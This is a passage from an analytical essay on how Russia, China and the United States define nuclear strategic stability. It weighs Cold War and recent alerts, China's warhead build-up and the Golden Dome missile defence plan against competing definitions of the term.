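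Others want the arsenal mainly to stop what they see as Western bullying, especially in the former Soviet region. Rojansky thinks they need parity less. If the threat of a nuclear strike on one American city would deter Washington from interfering in places that matter much more to Russia than to the United States, a few hundred extra warheads add little. They may therefore accept deeper cuts than the traditionalists would, but they would gain little from a treaty that set equal ceilings and left NATO free to expand.

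Some Russians don't accept that the West is so threatening. General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's strategic missile forces, complained that many officials assume Russia is the reason for whatever NATO does, even when it isn't, which he called "a genetic problem". Rojansky also suspects that some organisations invoke strategic stability to protect their own budgets and influence. An American negotiator may therefore hear different Russian definitions from a missile designer, a diplomat and a retired general.

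### Whether the concept fits an unequal relationship

Chinese specialists had a more basic doubt about whether the theory of strategic stability applied to their country. Strategists had developed it around two superpowers with arsenals of similar size, and in 2008 Li Bin and Nie Hongyi examined how far it fitted China and the United States, whose forces were very unequal. Lora Saalman, who surveyed Chinese writing for Colby and Gerson's volume, found that many Chinese experts judged the relationship by "comprehensive national power", which combines economic, political and military strength, and so saw the nuclear balance as only a small part of stability. Some also read American requests for strategic stability talks as a tactic to make China reveal more about its forces while the United States stayed ahead.

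The narrow definition doesn't require equal arsenals. A state with 50 missiles on undetectable submarines could deter a first strike by a state with 5,000. To that extent, the objection about symmetry is based on the arsenals the superpowers happened to have.

But inequality does affect how much an agreement would weaken each side. Suppose two governments, one with 500 missiles and the other with 50, both disclose where they keep them. The larger force loses little, since an attacker would struggle to destroy all 500 anyway. The smaller force may have been relying on the attacker not knowing where to aim, so disclosure would weaken it much more. A Chinese official could therefore accept every step of Schelling's argument and still reasonably refuse equal transparency.

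Saalman reported that China wanted to match the kinds of weapons the United States had, rather than the number. Chinese experts thought the Soviet Union had damaged its economy by pursuing numerical parity. They also believed that Washington negotiates seriously only with an adversary that has the same systems, and some explained China's anti-satellite and missile interception tests as a way to get American attention. The point about numbers is less convincing now. *中ロ「戦略的安定に関する共同声明」について* (Yamaguchi, 2025), a commentary for Japan's defence research institute, describes a large expansion of China's nuclear forces that Beijing has not explained.

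In 2013 Saalman thought stability based on interdependence was the alternative most likely to be accepted in China. A country has another reason not to start a nuclear war if the war would ruin its own economy. China also had a stronger negotiating position on economic issues than on warhead numbers.

Saalman was sceptical. Her best argument was that China and Taiwan already had close economic and cultural ties, which Beijing would have to disregard before a war over the island could begin. It is hard to see why its economic ties with the United States would then restrain it. She also warned that a broad agenda would let China take part in talks without giving up secrecy or weapons.

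### What Russia and China have signed together

On 25 June 2016, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping signed a joint statement on global strategic stability, which their diplomats sent to the UN secretary-general with a covering letter (the United Nations' *Письмо представителей Китая и Российской Федерации при Организации Объединенных Наций* (2016)). The two presidents objected to the habit of treating strategic stability as a purely military concept from the field of nuclear weapons. They proposed to regard it as a state of international relations in which governments meet two sets of conditions:

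- In politics, they obey international law and the UN Charter on the use of force, respect the legitimate interests of all states and peoples, and do not interfere in other countries' political life.
- In military affairs, they keep only the forces that their security requires and settle differences through dialogue. They also avoid build-ups and alliances that others might see as a threat and feel forced to answer.

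The last condition resembles arms race stability, but it applies to any force or alliance that another state finds threatening, whether or not anyone fears a nuclear first strike. The political conditions are broader still. Taken literally, they imply that Russia's annexation of Crimea two years earlier had damaged strategic stability, although neither president drew that conclusion.

Putin and Xi reaffirmed these principles in June 2019 in a second statement, included in the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2019). They issued a third in Moscow on 8 May 2025. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) is the official English text. The statements' subjects changed considerably over the nine years.

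| | 2016 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | American systems in Europe and north-east Asia | US withdrawal from the 1972 treaty; planned defences in space | Golden Dome, the planned US national shield |
| Long-range precision weapons | "Prompt global strike" and similar systems | Not named | Disarming strikes; American missiles near Russia and China; allies' own missiles |
| Space | Ban on weapons in space | Ban on weapons in space | Ban on weapons in space; commercial satellites in wars |
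| Alliances | General restraint in forming or enlarging them | Nuclear weapons based on allies' territory | Expansion near other nuclear states; nuclear guarantees to allies; AUKUS, the Australian-British-American partnership |
| Other subjects | Chemical and biological terrorism | Missile treaties, nuclear testing, the Iran nuclear deal, new technology | Military AI, export controls, biological research, Japanese chemical weapons left in China |

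In the strongest and most traditional passage of their 2025 statement, Russia and China described an attack in which high-precision conventional weapons, perhaps together with nuclear ones, destroy most of a state's missiles and a missile defence stops the "radically weakened" retaliation. The table of 50 and 500 missiles illustrates this danger. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, reads the passage as an accusation that Washington is deliberately acquiring a first-strike capability. The two governments also insisted that offensive and defensive weapons must be considered together, as McNamara had told the Soviets in the 1960s.

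Other parts of the same statement have no such connection. Abandoned chemical weapons from the Second World War endanger people in China, but they don't affect any government's reasons for launching a nuclear missile. The nuclear guarantees are a mixed case, because American weapons based in Europe could threaten Russian forces but also reassure allies.

Putin and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing on 20 May 2026, in a general statement on their partnership. Friends of Socialist China, a site sympathetic to Beijing, summarises it in *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*. According to this summary, they regretted that the United States had not voluntarily kept to the New START limits after the treaty expired, and again condemned Golden Dome and the deployment of American missiles abroad. The statement also covers sports exchanges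 and the protection of the Amur tiger, so including a topic does not by itself mean they consider it part of strategic stability.

### The phrase in Xi's summit with Trump

Less than a week before he met Putin, Xi had used "strategic stability" in a very different sense with Donald Trump. Xinhua's *New vision charts course for China, U.S. to get along* reports that he proposed a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", which he defined by cooperation, moderate competition, manageable differences and the promise of peace. This definition has nothing to do with missiles, and is much closer to the interdependence that Saalman had described, and to the American idea of mutual assured stability, than to the complaint about Golden Dome. Yet The Star's *Xi and Putin unite to criticise US* (2026) reports that he and Putin called Golden Dome a threat to global strategic stability at their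 summit on 20 May.

The two usages are compatible if missile defence is one of the differences that China wants to manage. But a listener needs to know which usage Xi means, because a trade agreement could improve "constructive strategic stability" even while Golden Dome made China less able to retaliate with its missiles.

It is uncertain what Washington means by "constructive strategic stability". CNA's *‘Constructive strategic stability’* notes that the first White House account of the talks left the phrase out. The White House later adopted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, but Beijing explained it in much more detail. A Carnegie Endowment analysis treats Trump's acceptance of the framework as significant but adds that the two sides probably interpret it differently.

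The new formula includes one Chinese concession, Xi's acceptance of competition within limits. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* points out that Chinese leaders had spent the previous decade objecting to any description of the relationship as competition. Benhami's (2026) Xinhua column *Strategic stability, a new framework for China-U.S. relations*, published after Xi's return visit to the United States in September, presents the idea as a way to live with differences that neither government can soon resolve. It adds that this would require each side to take the other's interests into account.

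### A real fear and a useful lever

Rojansky reads much of Russia's language as part of a "great power gambit", in which a weaker Russia threatens to upset strategic stability so that the United States will treat it as an equal. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned that American missile defences could justify leaving New START. Dmitry Rogozin, then deputy prime minister, threatened to end cooperation on a supply route to Afghanistan that NATO badly needed. Rojansky observes that carrying out some of these threats would have hurt Moscow at least as much as Washington, so they look more like bids for attention than plans.

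The Chinese case also shows signs of bargaining. Li Yaqi, a researcher in Singapore, told CNA that "the side that names the relationship is the side setting its terms". Semafor's *The US and China's delicate, new equilibrium* interprets Xi's phrase as both a reassurance and a warning, with American arms sales to Taiwan as the first test. If Washington accepts that strategic stability includes respect for China's central interests, Beijing can say that an arms sale breaches what Trump has already agreed to.

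Yamaguchi points to what the joint statements leave out. Russia and China blame the United States for the decline in stability, but do not mention Russia's invasion of Ukraine or China's nuclear build-up. They condemn the militarisation of space, although China destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2007 and left a large cloud of debris. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an opponent could mistake one for the other in a war.

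These omissions are evidence of bias but only weak evidence of insincerity. Governments rarely list their own weapons among threats to peace, and a state can sincerely fear missile defences while building missiles that frighten its neighbours. Yamaguchi himself accepts that China has long cared about being able to retaliate after a first strike and objects to missile defence for that reason.

Judging the complaints one at a time is more useful. Russia and China's fear for their retaliatory forces appears in the joint statements from 2016 to 2026, and it follows from simple arithmetic that American strategists used themselves. A government with the same forces would have reason to make that complaint even if it wanted nothing else from Washington. The case for a bargaining motive is stronger for complaints that come and go with current disputes, such as those over the Iran deal or export controls,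 and for those that ask others to follow rules Russia and China don't follow themselves.

Russia's agreements with the United States support the same conclusion. The *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Principles of Strategic Stability* (2000), issued by Putin and Bill Clinton, refers to "strategic nuclear stability" and calls the capability for deterrence a key aspect of it. The *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Vladimir Vladimirovich Putin of Russia* (2021) emphasises predictability, arms control and a lower risk of war. Joint texts are compromises, so these are not pure statements of Russian belief, but Putin agreed to both without first settling the future of NATO or the conventional balance.

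A sincere concern can also make agreement harder if a government ties it to everything else. Suppose a treaty requires the two sides to settle five separate disputes, and each has an even chance of being settled. If the chances are independent, the probability of settling all five is only about 3 per cent. This figure is too low where governments can trade one issue for another, for instance by exchanging limits on missile defence for limits on new missiles. It is more realistic when neither side has much to offer on the linked issues, such as NATO membership and Taiwan.

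### Whether the adversary has to accept the definition

Yost raised a problem that agreeing on a definition would not solve. American strategists had made mutual vulnerability the foundation of stability, but he argued that Soviet leaders never accepted it as a goal. Consistent with his argument, the Soviet Union kept a missile defence around Moscow, dug deep shelters for its leaders, ran a large civil defence programme and deployed heavy missiles that could attack American silos. Rojansky's account of a country that expects to have to survive major wars also fits. If the Soviet Union was trying to escape mutual vulnerability, the American theory may have described a relationship that only the Americans believed existed.

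Acton replies that stability didn't depend on Soviet agreement. It came mostly from each side's unilateral decisions to make its own forces survivable.

The reply holds up well in the earlier two-sided example, where side B's threshold for striking was 50 per cent when both forces were vulnerable. If only side A puts its missiles on submarines, B's loss from striking first rises to 97 and its threshold to 97 per cent. A false alarm that raises B's estimate of the chance of an attack to 55 per cent then no longer gives it a reason to fire, and A has no reason to fire in anticipation. This is true even if B believes that nuclear wars are winnable in principle and that mutual vulnerability is an American delusion, as long as it recognises that it can't find the submarines.

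Yost's evidence matters more over a longer period. If B refuses to accept its vulnerability, it can build defences against A's missiles or learn to track A's submarines. If a defence reduced what B would lose by striking first from 97 to 70, B's threshold would fall to 70 per cent, and A would have to buy more missiles to restore the old position. Unilateral measures can keep working, but they become more expensive, and the competition may worsen relations. Acton's joint definition includes arms race stability, so by his own standard the adversary's attitude matters more than it would if he were concerned only with crises.

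The roles have also partly reversed since the Cold War. Russia and China now defend the link between offensive and defensive weapons, while the United States plans a shield against missiles from "peer and near-peer adversaries" and has traditionally refused to recognise mutual vulnerability with China. Yamaguchi explains that Japan might welcome that refusal because accepting mutual vulnerability could weaken the American guarantee, as in West Germany's case, and make a limited war more likely. Russia and China have not fully embraced mutual vulnerability either, since Russia still defends Moscow against missiles and China has tested interceptors.

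A definition of strategic stability can help a government choose its own submarines or warning systems even if its adversary doesn't accept it. Agreement matters more when the government's safety depends on the adversary not building something, such as missile defences. Even then, the two sides can agree on a limit without agreeing on the theory behind it, as Podvig thinks the superpowers did in 1972. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on the words "strategic stability", but the White House's list of results was mostly about trade.

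## Whether fear of a first strike causes wars and arms build-ups

The dispute over how to define strategic stability depends partly on how often governments build, move or ready nuclear weapons because they fear a first strike. A narrow term for the effects of that fear is useful if they often do, but the broad definitions are closer to the causes of war if they seldom do and wars come from political choices. Acton supports the narrow side with cases from 1962, 1969, 1978 and 1983, none of which ended in nuclear use.

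### China's alert of October 1969

The clearest case began as a border dispute between China and the Soviet Union, which Michael Gerson reconstructed in 2010 for CNA, an American research organisation. During the night of 1 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers dug in on the disputed river island of Zhenbao, and the next day they opened fire on Soviet border guards. Gerson thinks Mao Zedong intended a limited attack to deter Soviet aggression, but it had the opposite effect. Soviet forces fought a much larger battle on the island on 15 March, and Moscow put its rocket forces in the Far East on alert for several days. Soviet broadcasters boasted in Mandarin about the range of their country's nuclear rockets.

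Beijing took few precautions at first. In July, four Chinese marshals advised the leadership that a major Soviet attack was unlikely. On 13 August, a large Soviet ambush on another part of the border surprised Mao. Two weeks later, CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that Moscow had been asking Eastern European governments about an attack on China's nuclear facilities. The same day, China set up a group to plan the evacuation of its cities and told people to dig air-raid shelters.

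The CIA credited China with fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, few enough for a capable enemy to destroy in one attack. By mid-October Chinese leaders feared that Moscow would use border talks as cover for a nuclear strike. Mao and others left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, for the only time according to CNA. O'Neill, in *Nixon intervention saved China from Soviet nuclear attack*, reports that Lin Biao, the defence minister, also ordered 940,000 soldiers and 4,000 aircraft to scatter from their bases. (Gerson found no archival support for the story in O'Neill's title.)

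There is good evidence that China's leaders were afraid. Their preparations closely followed news of the Soviet inquiries, and they acted as if they expected to be bombed. In a report described by the National Security Archive, State Department analysts thought the fear was genuine but suspected that Beijing was also using the danger to unite the country. A wish for unity would explain the rallies and shelters, but not why the leaders themselves fled. They had little reliable evidence for their fear, but Acton counts mistaken fears too.

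The origins of the 1969 Sino-Soviet crisis fit the broad definition better, because neither side was acting from fear of a nuclear first strike when the shooting began in March. That fear arose in August, and by October it had produced an alert that greatly increased the danger of accidental escalation. It had also led China to negotiate, so a strategist who wants adversaries to worry about a disarming attack could cite the crisis as support too.

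### Khrushchev's missiles and the alert of 1962

Until 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been content with a small force of long-range nuclear weapons. Early that year he learned that American officials had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, whom Acton follows, think the news raised fears that Washington was eager to exploit its lead, and that it helped persuade Khrushchev to send two existing types of missile, the SS-4 and SS-5, to Cuba.

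Khrushchev gave his colleagues a different reason. "Our whole operation was to deter the USA so they don't attack Cuba," he told them on 22 October 1962, according to minutes that Vandenbroeck quotes. By then he knew that Kennedy was about to address the American people, so he had reason to make the plan sound defensive. But he was speaking in private, and protecting Cuba from invasion is a plausible aim. That aim differs from protecting Soviet missiles from a nuclear attack, so only part of the deployment, and nobody can say how much, counts as strategic instability in Acton's sense.

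The choice of weapons adds some doubt about whether fear of a first strike led the Soviet Union to put missiles in Cuba. Missiles there could reach many more American targets than the same missiles in the Soviet Union, so the deployment quickly enlarged the force that could strike the United States. But they stood within easy range of American aircraft, which made them a poor way to build a force that could survive an attack. A government that feared a first strike might still have wanted them, because more missiles in more places are harder to destroy all at once.

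Acton's next case is the Soviet alert during the crisis itself. Acton cites declassified American documents that indicate an alert on 24 October and a Pentagon history that mentions one for submarines, although many historians have assumed that Soviet nuclear forces stayed off alert. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, also records that the Soviet alliance declared a joint alert on 23 October. Norris (2012) reports that on 21 November Moscow announced seven measures to reduce readiness, starting with its strategic rocket troops, so it had presumably raised their readiness earlier. The extent of the alert is less certain. Fifty years after the crisis, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear Notebook* (2012) observed that nobody had fully accounted for the nuclear weapons that either side had ready.

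The motive is even less certain. The United States had dispersed its B-47 bombers and put its Strategic Air Command one step below maximum readiness, so Soviet commanders had good reason to fear for their forces. But they also had reason to show resolve, and to prepare for a war over Cuba that might begin with conventional weapons. Acton's evidence is about whether they raised the alert, so any reason for raising it has to be inferred.

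### Submarines off the East Coast and a NATO exercise

In August 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American East Coast. The United States raised the alert at five bomber bases and then dispersed the aircraft. Submarines close to shore leave bombers less time to take off, so this was Wohlstetter's old problem of aircraft caught on the ground. Of the cases on Acton's list, this one has the most direct link between a threat to particular weapons and a move to protect them. Acton's only source is a *Newsweek* article from January 1981. If the article is right, the case also shows that such a response can be mild, since the United States moved some aircraft and no crisis followed.

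Acton is more cautious about November 1983, when NATO's exercise Able Archer 83 rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. He writes only that the Soviet Union may have alerted some of its nuclear forces, citing an American intelligence estimate from May 1984. Yost, in *Strategic stability in the Cold War*, quotes Gordon Barrass's account that Soviet military intelligence "did not flinch" when the exercise command post signalled a simulated missile launch, because it knew this was an exercise. Yost concludes that the Soviet Union was not about to attack.

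Barrass's account doesn't rule out an alert, because a government can load aircraft as a precaution without expecting to use them. In 2015 the US government released a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which described heightened readiness among Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland. That makes an alert more likely than it seemed when Acton wrote. But the case that serious fear lay behind it is no stronger, since the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020, using archives from the former Soviet bloc, that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent attack.

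### Inferring motives from alerts

The American nuclear alert of October 1969 shows how hard it is to establish motives. Some historians think President Nixon wanted to put pressure on his opponents over Vietnam, and others think he wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China. *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the editors of the State Department's documentary history found no definitive explanation. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in November that he could not easily judge the operation's success because its objectives were unknown. Historians have fewer documents on the Soviet and Chinese alerts, so they should be even more cautious about explaining those.

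Even if the motive for Acton's four alerts were certain, they would provide little evidence about the risk of war. If each alert had a 1 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, all four would pass safely about 96 per cent of the time. At 20 per cent each, they would still do so about 41 per cent of the time. Four safe outcomes are therefore too few to establish whether the risk was small or large. The alerts can show that fear of attack sometimes changes what governments do with their weapons, but the claim that such fear could start a nuclear war still depends on Schelling's reasoning about incentives.

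### July 1914 and Pearl Harbor

Since no nuclear war had occurred, early strategists took their examples from older wars. In the popular account of July 1914, each European army believed that mobilising late would put it at a great disadvantage, so all of them hurried into a war that nobody wanted. Gavin, in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, calls this reading distorted and writes that most historians now see the war as the result of deliberate political decisions. Marc Trachtenberg thinks strategists wrongly concluded that generals must be kept under tight control, when they should have asked what governments could have done politically before and during the crisis.

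Pearl Harbor, the model for an attack out of the blue, came after the Roosevelt administration had demanded that Japan renounce its alliance with Germany and Italy, give up its gains in South-East Asia and leave China. Gavin writes that both governments understood how likely these demands made war. He compares them to a hypothetical American demand in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union abandon Eastern Europe, made while the United States denied it resources it needed to survive. Although American officials foresaw the risk of war with Japan, the choice of Hawaii surprised them because they had thought an attack on the Philippines far more likely.

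If Gavin and Trachtenberg are right, military technology did not push states that were satisfied with the status quo into war in 1914 or 1941. That doesn't contradict Acton, who claims only that vulnerable forces make a bad crisis more dangerous. Pearl Harbor partly fits his claim, because the exposed American fleet gave Japan a reason to strike first once its leaders expected war. But Japan attacked to keep the fleet from interfering with its conquests, not to forestall an American attack. Acton's definition leaves out the temptation that an enemy's vulnerable forces can create for a government that isn't afraid of being attacked.

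Even the modest claim is harder to support with July 1914. Some historians have held that the war could have stayed local if military pressures had not spread it. Gavin thinks later work has undermined this version too, though he relies mostly on other historians' conclusions rather than re-examining the documents. The disputed history may have done some good. Yost notes that Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, an account of miscalculation in 1914, deeply impressed Kennedy. During the Cuban missile crisis, he told his brother that he would not push the Russians an inch further than necessary.

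Yost also uses that crisis to argue against the narrow view. By a count he cites, the United States had at least nine times as many deliverable warheads as the Soviet Union, yet the two sides avoided war. He thinks the choices of Kennedy and Khrushchev mattered more than their forces. Acton can answer that an inferior force may still deter. Kennedy warned congressional leaders that a Soviet missile barrage could kill many millions of Americans, so he evidently did not think a first strike would make the United States safe.

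### Arms races without wars

Gavin is also sceptical that arms races cause wars. The most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth century was between the British and French navies, yet the two countries did not come close to fighting each other. Both fought other powers with which they had no such race. This case shows that arms races don't always lead to war, but not that they never make it more likely. Statistics would not easily settle the matter either, because states tend to arm against countries they already expect to fight, so hostility could cause both the arms race and the war.

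The narrow definition depends more on whether fear produces build-ups. Three writers with different views cite the same history of the US-Soviet arms competition, which Ernest May, John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe completed for the Pentagon in 1981. Acton cites it for the claim that worries about survival helped cause the Soviet build-up of long-range forces in 1962. Gavin cites it as largely ruling out arms racing as an explanation for either side's decisions. Yost quotes its judgement that Soviet leaders thought the best deterrent was a visible readiness to fight a nuclear war and survive it.

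These readings are compatible. Moscow could have reacted to a frightening weakness in 1962 and then followed its own plans rather than responding to each American purchase. If so, fear of a first strike explains when the build-up started but explains much less about its eventual size.

### The Soviet build-up after parity

American theorists had expected the build-up to stop. In the 1960s Robert McNamara judged that the ability to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry in retaliation would deter an attack. His aides assumed that Soviet leaders thought in similar terms and would need no more missiles if the United States did not threaten their retaliatory force. The 1972 treaty sharply limited American missile defences and left American cities exposed, which by this theory should have removed the reason for adding missiles. Over the following decade,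 however, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its force of accurate land-based missiles.

Yost argues that the theory failed because its authors treated the two countries as interchangeable. He relies on interviews that John Hines and his colleagues conducted with former Soviet officials. The officials had not regarded parity as stable, since new technology could upset it at any time, and they thought the Soviet Union would be safer if it were ahead. Hines also found that the arms industry used its political influence to deliver more weapons than the armed forces had requested, including some they did not want.

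The kind of weapon the Soviet Union built also supports Yost's argument. According to figures he cites from Alexei Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, about 70 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads were on multiple-warhead missiles in fixed silos by the late 1970s and early 1980s. A government that mainly feared a first strike would have had good reason to put more of them on submarines or mobile launchers. Soviet negotiators claimed that their largest missile, the SS-18, was stabilising because its ability to destroy American silos would discourage Washington from exploiting a crisis. American officials called it the most destabilising weapon in existence because it could carry out a disarming strike and was itself vulnerable to one.

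Acton replies that the Soviet build-up refutes only a careless version of the theory, because the concept of arms race stability does not imply that fear is the only reason to build weapons. He says a secure second-strike capability was necessary for the Soviet Union to stop building, but not sufficient. He thinks a better test is whether states start to build when they fear for their forces, and he believes the Soviet decisions of 1962 support the theory on that test.

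This is a reasonable reply, but it makes his claim hard to refute. If a build-up stops once a force is secure, fear explains it, and if the build-up continues, some other motive has taken over. The test also needs states that were not afraid, for comparison. Suppose a historian found the following, in invented figures:

| | Started a build-up | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ten states that feared for their forces | 8 | 2 |
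| Ten states that did not | 8 | 2 |

Eight states would fit Acton's claim even though fear would have made no difference. His own list can't show whether fear makes a difference, because he chose cases in which a state had changed its forces. There are also too few nuclear-armed states to fill in the table with real cases and be confident in the result.

Individual cases could still count against him. A state might have believed its forces were vulnerable to attack and been able to afford to protect them, but done nothing for years. Or a build-up might have begun before the fear that supposedly caused it, or mostly added weapons more vulnerable than the old ones. China after 1969 comes close to the first case. It had feared a Soviet first strike enough to evacuate its leaders, but it kept a small arsenal for decades, and Gavin describes it as relatively relaxed about much stronger rivals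 until quite recently.

Acton could answer that China was poor and protected its missiles by making them mobile instead of building many more. His definition does count improvements in quality. But every nuclear-armed state has mobile missiles or missile submarines, and Acton says only that survivability "presumably" motivated most of these programmes. If any such modernisation is evidence of fear, almost every case fits his claim, so the fit is weak evidence for it.

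### China's present build-up

China's recent expansion is a better test because it is still under way. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 nuclear warheads in January 2025, about 100 more than a year earlier. In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that the stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China has also built more than 300 silos for long-range missiles, and the Pentagon believed that more than 100 of them held missiles.

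The main explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What it would lead one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Early warning, submarines, mobile missiles and decoy silos | Growth at the same pace after Chinese leaders consider retaliation secure |
| Coercive leverage | More weapons than retaliation needs, and nuclear threats in disputes | Repeated crises without such threats |
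| Cover for conventional war | Bolder conventional action once retaliation is secure | No change in conduct around Taiwan as the arsenal grows |
| Status | Visible weapons of every type that the United States has | Heavy spending on concealment and other measures that nobody sees |

Leaving some silos empty fits the survivability explanation well. If 100 missiles are spread among 300 silos and an attacker can't tell which silos are full, he has to fire at all of them. At two warheads per silo, destroying the 100 missiles takes 600 warheads. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese specialist, argued in 2013 that Beijing wanted to keep Washington uncertain about whether a first strike would work, which is easier than guaranteeing retaliation. Relying on uncertainty also lets leaders keep tight control over their weapons, whereas guaranteeing retaliation might require them to give officers authority to launch.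 Hiding which silos are full adds to Washington's uncertainty. Filling the empty silos would fit all four explanations, because it would leave China with more missiles after an attack but also give it more to use first or to threaten with.

Survivability alone does not easily explain the timing of China's build-up. Chinese specialists had worried about American missile defences and precision weapons for many years while the arsenal stayed small. The threat may have grown until a small force no longer seemed enough, China may have become rich enough to act on an old fear, or its leaders may have come to want something more from nuclear weapons. The first two possibilities support Acton's view and the third does not, but all three would produce a build-up that started at about the same time.

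The motives also overlap in the forces they require. A government that wants to fight a conventional war over Taiwan without facing nuclear threats needs a force that can survive an American attack, and so does one that fears such an attack but has no plans for Taiwan. Both would buy much the same weapons at first. They should differ later, because a government concerned only with retaliation ought to slow down once it has enough survivable missiles, while one seeking leverage or equal status with Washington might keep building.

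The United States may change the conditions of the test before that point. If it builds the Golden Dome missile defence, China will need more missiles to be sure of retaliating. Without a new American defence, growth past 1,000 warheads would have been fairly good evidence that China had some motive beyond survivability. With Golden Dome under construction, Chinese leaders could build that many because they want to coerce Taiwan's defenders or because they doubt that their missiles would get through.

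## What each definition says about the same disputes

Golden Dome is also a useful case for comparing definitions, because people who define strategic stability differently disagree about whether the shield is destabilising at all. If broadening the term has made it less useful for analysis, that should be noticeable when analysts apply each definition to the same disputes.

A definition isn't true or false, but it can help or hinder someone who has to judge a weapon or a treaty. The comparison here uses four criteria:

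- The definition separates stable cases from unstable ones, so that some real situations fall on each side.
- An analyst who applies it could turn out to be wrong, because some possible evidence would count against the verdict.
- It points to a remedy, since knowing why a case is unstable suggests what to change.
- It exposes trade-offs, so that a policy which improves stability but damages something else doesn't look like a pure gain.

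These criteria favour precise definitions. Walton and Gray could fairly object that a definition might meet all four and still leave out the main causes of war.

### Covering more cases by saying less

The Italian political scientist Giovanni Sartori worried about a similar loss of precision in his own field. In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970), he observed that scholars had begun to compare governments all over the world using terms drawn from Western experience. There had been about 80 states in 1946, and he expected 150 before long. The easiest way to make the old terms fit the new cases was to make them vaguer, which Sartori called "conceptual stretching". He warned that this let scholars cover more cases "only by saying less".

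The term "strategic stability" can become less informative as its definition broadens. An analyst who reports that two states have forces that can survive a first strike tells the reader something about their submarines and silos, and about how they might behave in a crisis. A report that neither state expects to gain by attacking the other could apply to almost any two states and contains no information about their nuclear weapons. A report that they have harmonious relations doesn't explain what keeps the peace either.

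Sartori accepted that scholars need general concepts, provided that evidence can test them. Scholars can make a concept more general by openly dropping one of its requirements, as Ford did when he replaced nuclear first strikes with any direct use of armed force between great powers. Stretching a concept means applying the old word to new cases without admitting which requirements no longer matter. When Russian officials use "strategic stability" for disputes over energy routes, they keep the term's association with preventing nuclear war but drop most of its content.

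Sartori also complained about colleagues who called something a matter of degree, or placed it on a continuum, without a way to measure it. Walton and Gray's scale from extremely stable to extremely unstable has this weakness. If two governments become friendlier while their missiles become easier to destroy, the scale gives no way to tell whether stability has risen or fallen.

People can apply Sartori's advice too strictly. In *Conceptual “Stretching” Revisited*, first printed in 1993, Collier and Mahon (2013) warn that analysts may abandon a category too early because a new case doesn't fit it perfectly. Some categories have a central example and variants that share only some of its features. A stepmother, for example, is a mother in some respects but not others. The US-Soviet relationship could be the central example of strategic stability, with the unequal US-China relationship as a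 variant. This is reasonable if the speaker makes clear which features the two cases share.

### Four definitions and four disputes

The table gives the verdict each definition supports. Russian officials have not published a single definition, so the last column is based on their usual statements.

| | Narrow definition | Vital-interests definition | Holistic definition | Russian official usage |
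|---|---|---|---|---|
| US homeland missile defence | Destabilising if Russia or China fears for its ability to retaliate | Acceptable against North Korea and Iran, or to protect command posts; unwise as a full shield against Russia or China | Depends on political relations | Destabilising without legal limits |
| Conventional weapons that can reach nuclear forces or command systems | Destabilising, but the wording needs repair | Destabilising against Russia and China; acceptable against weaker states | Depends on political relations | Destabilising |
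| NATO–Russia conventional balance | Outside the definition, unless the forces threaten nuclear weapons | Relevant, because the weaker side has more reason to rely on nuclear threats | One of the main factors | Destabilising while NATO is ahead |
| End of New START's limits | Depends on what each side deploys and what it can observe | Unequal numbers are acceptable if both sides can retaliate and have limited options | Mainly a symptom of bad relations | Destabilising, and Washington's fault |

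### Missile defence

The Trump administration plans to combine ground-based interceptors with sensors and weapons in orbit. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that such a system would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years and concluded that Russia or China could still overwhelm it, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which cites the *New York Times*.

Russia and China may have reason to complain about the shield even if they could overwhelm it with a full attack, because it might still stop the few missiles they had left after an American first strike.

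Under the narrow definition, Golden Dome is destabilising to the extent that Russian or Chinese leaders fear this sequence. The remedies are to limit the shield or make Russian and Chinese missiles harder to destroy. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, defend the traditional view that missile defence is destabilising. Payne and Dodge (2021), in *The Strategic Stability Dialogue*, argue that some missile defence is stabilising. If an opponent threatens to fire one or two missiles unless the United States abandons an ally, a defence that could stop those missiles weakens the threat. Both views could be correct, since a shield can make coercion harder while increasing fear of a first strike, much like policy B in the earlier example. An analyst who uses the narrow definition would report these effects separately.

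The current plan may be moving towards the limited defences that Colby accepted in *Defining Strategic Stability*. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes narrower aims than a defence against everything Russia or China could launch. (Decapitation means killing a country's leaders or cutting them off from their forces.)

Even this smaller defence would have two opposing effects under the narrow definition. A president who expected to survive an attack would have less reason to launch early. But Chinese planners would have to consider how quickly the United States could add interceptors once the sensors were in place.

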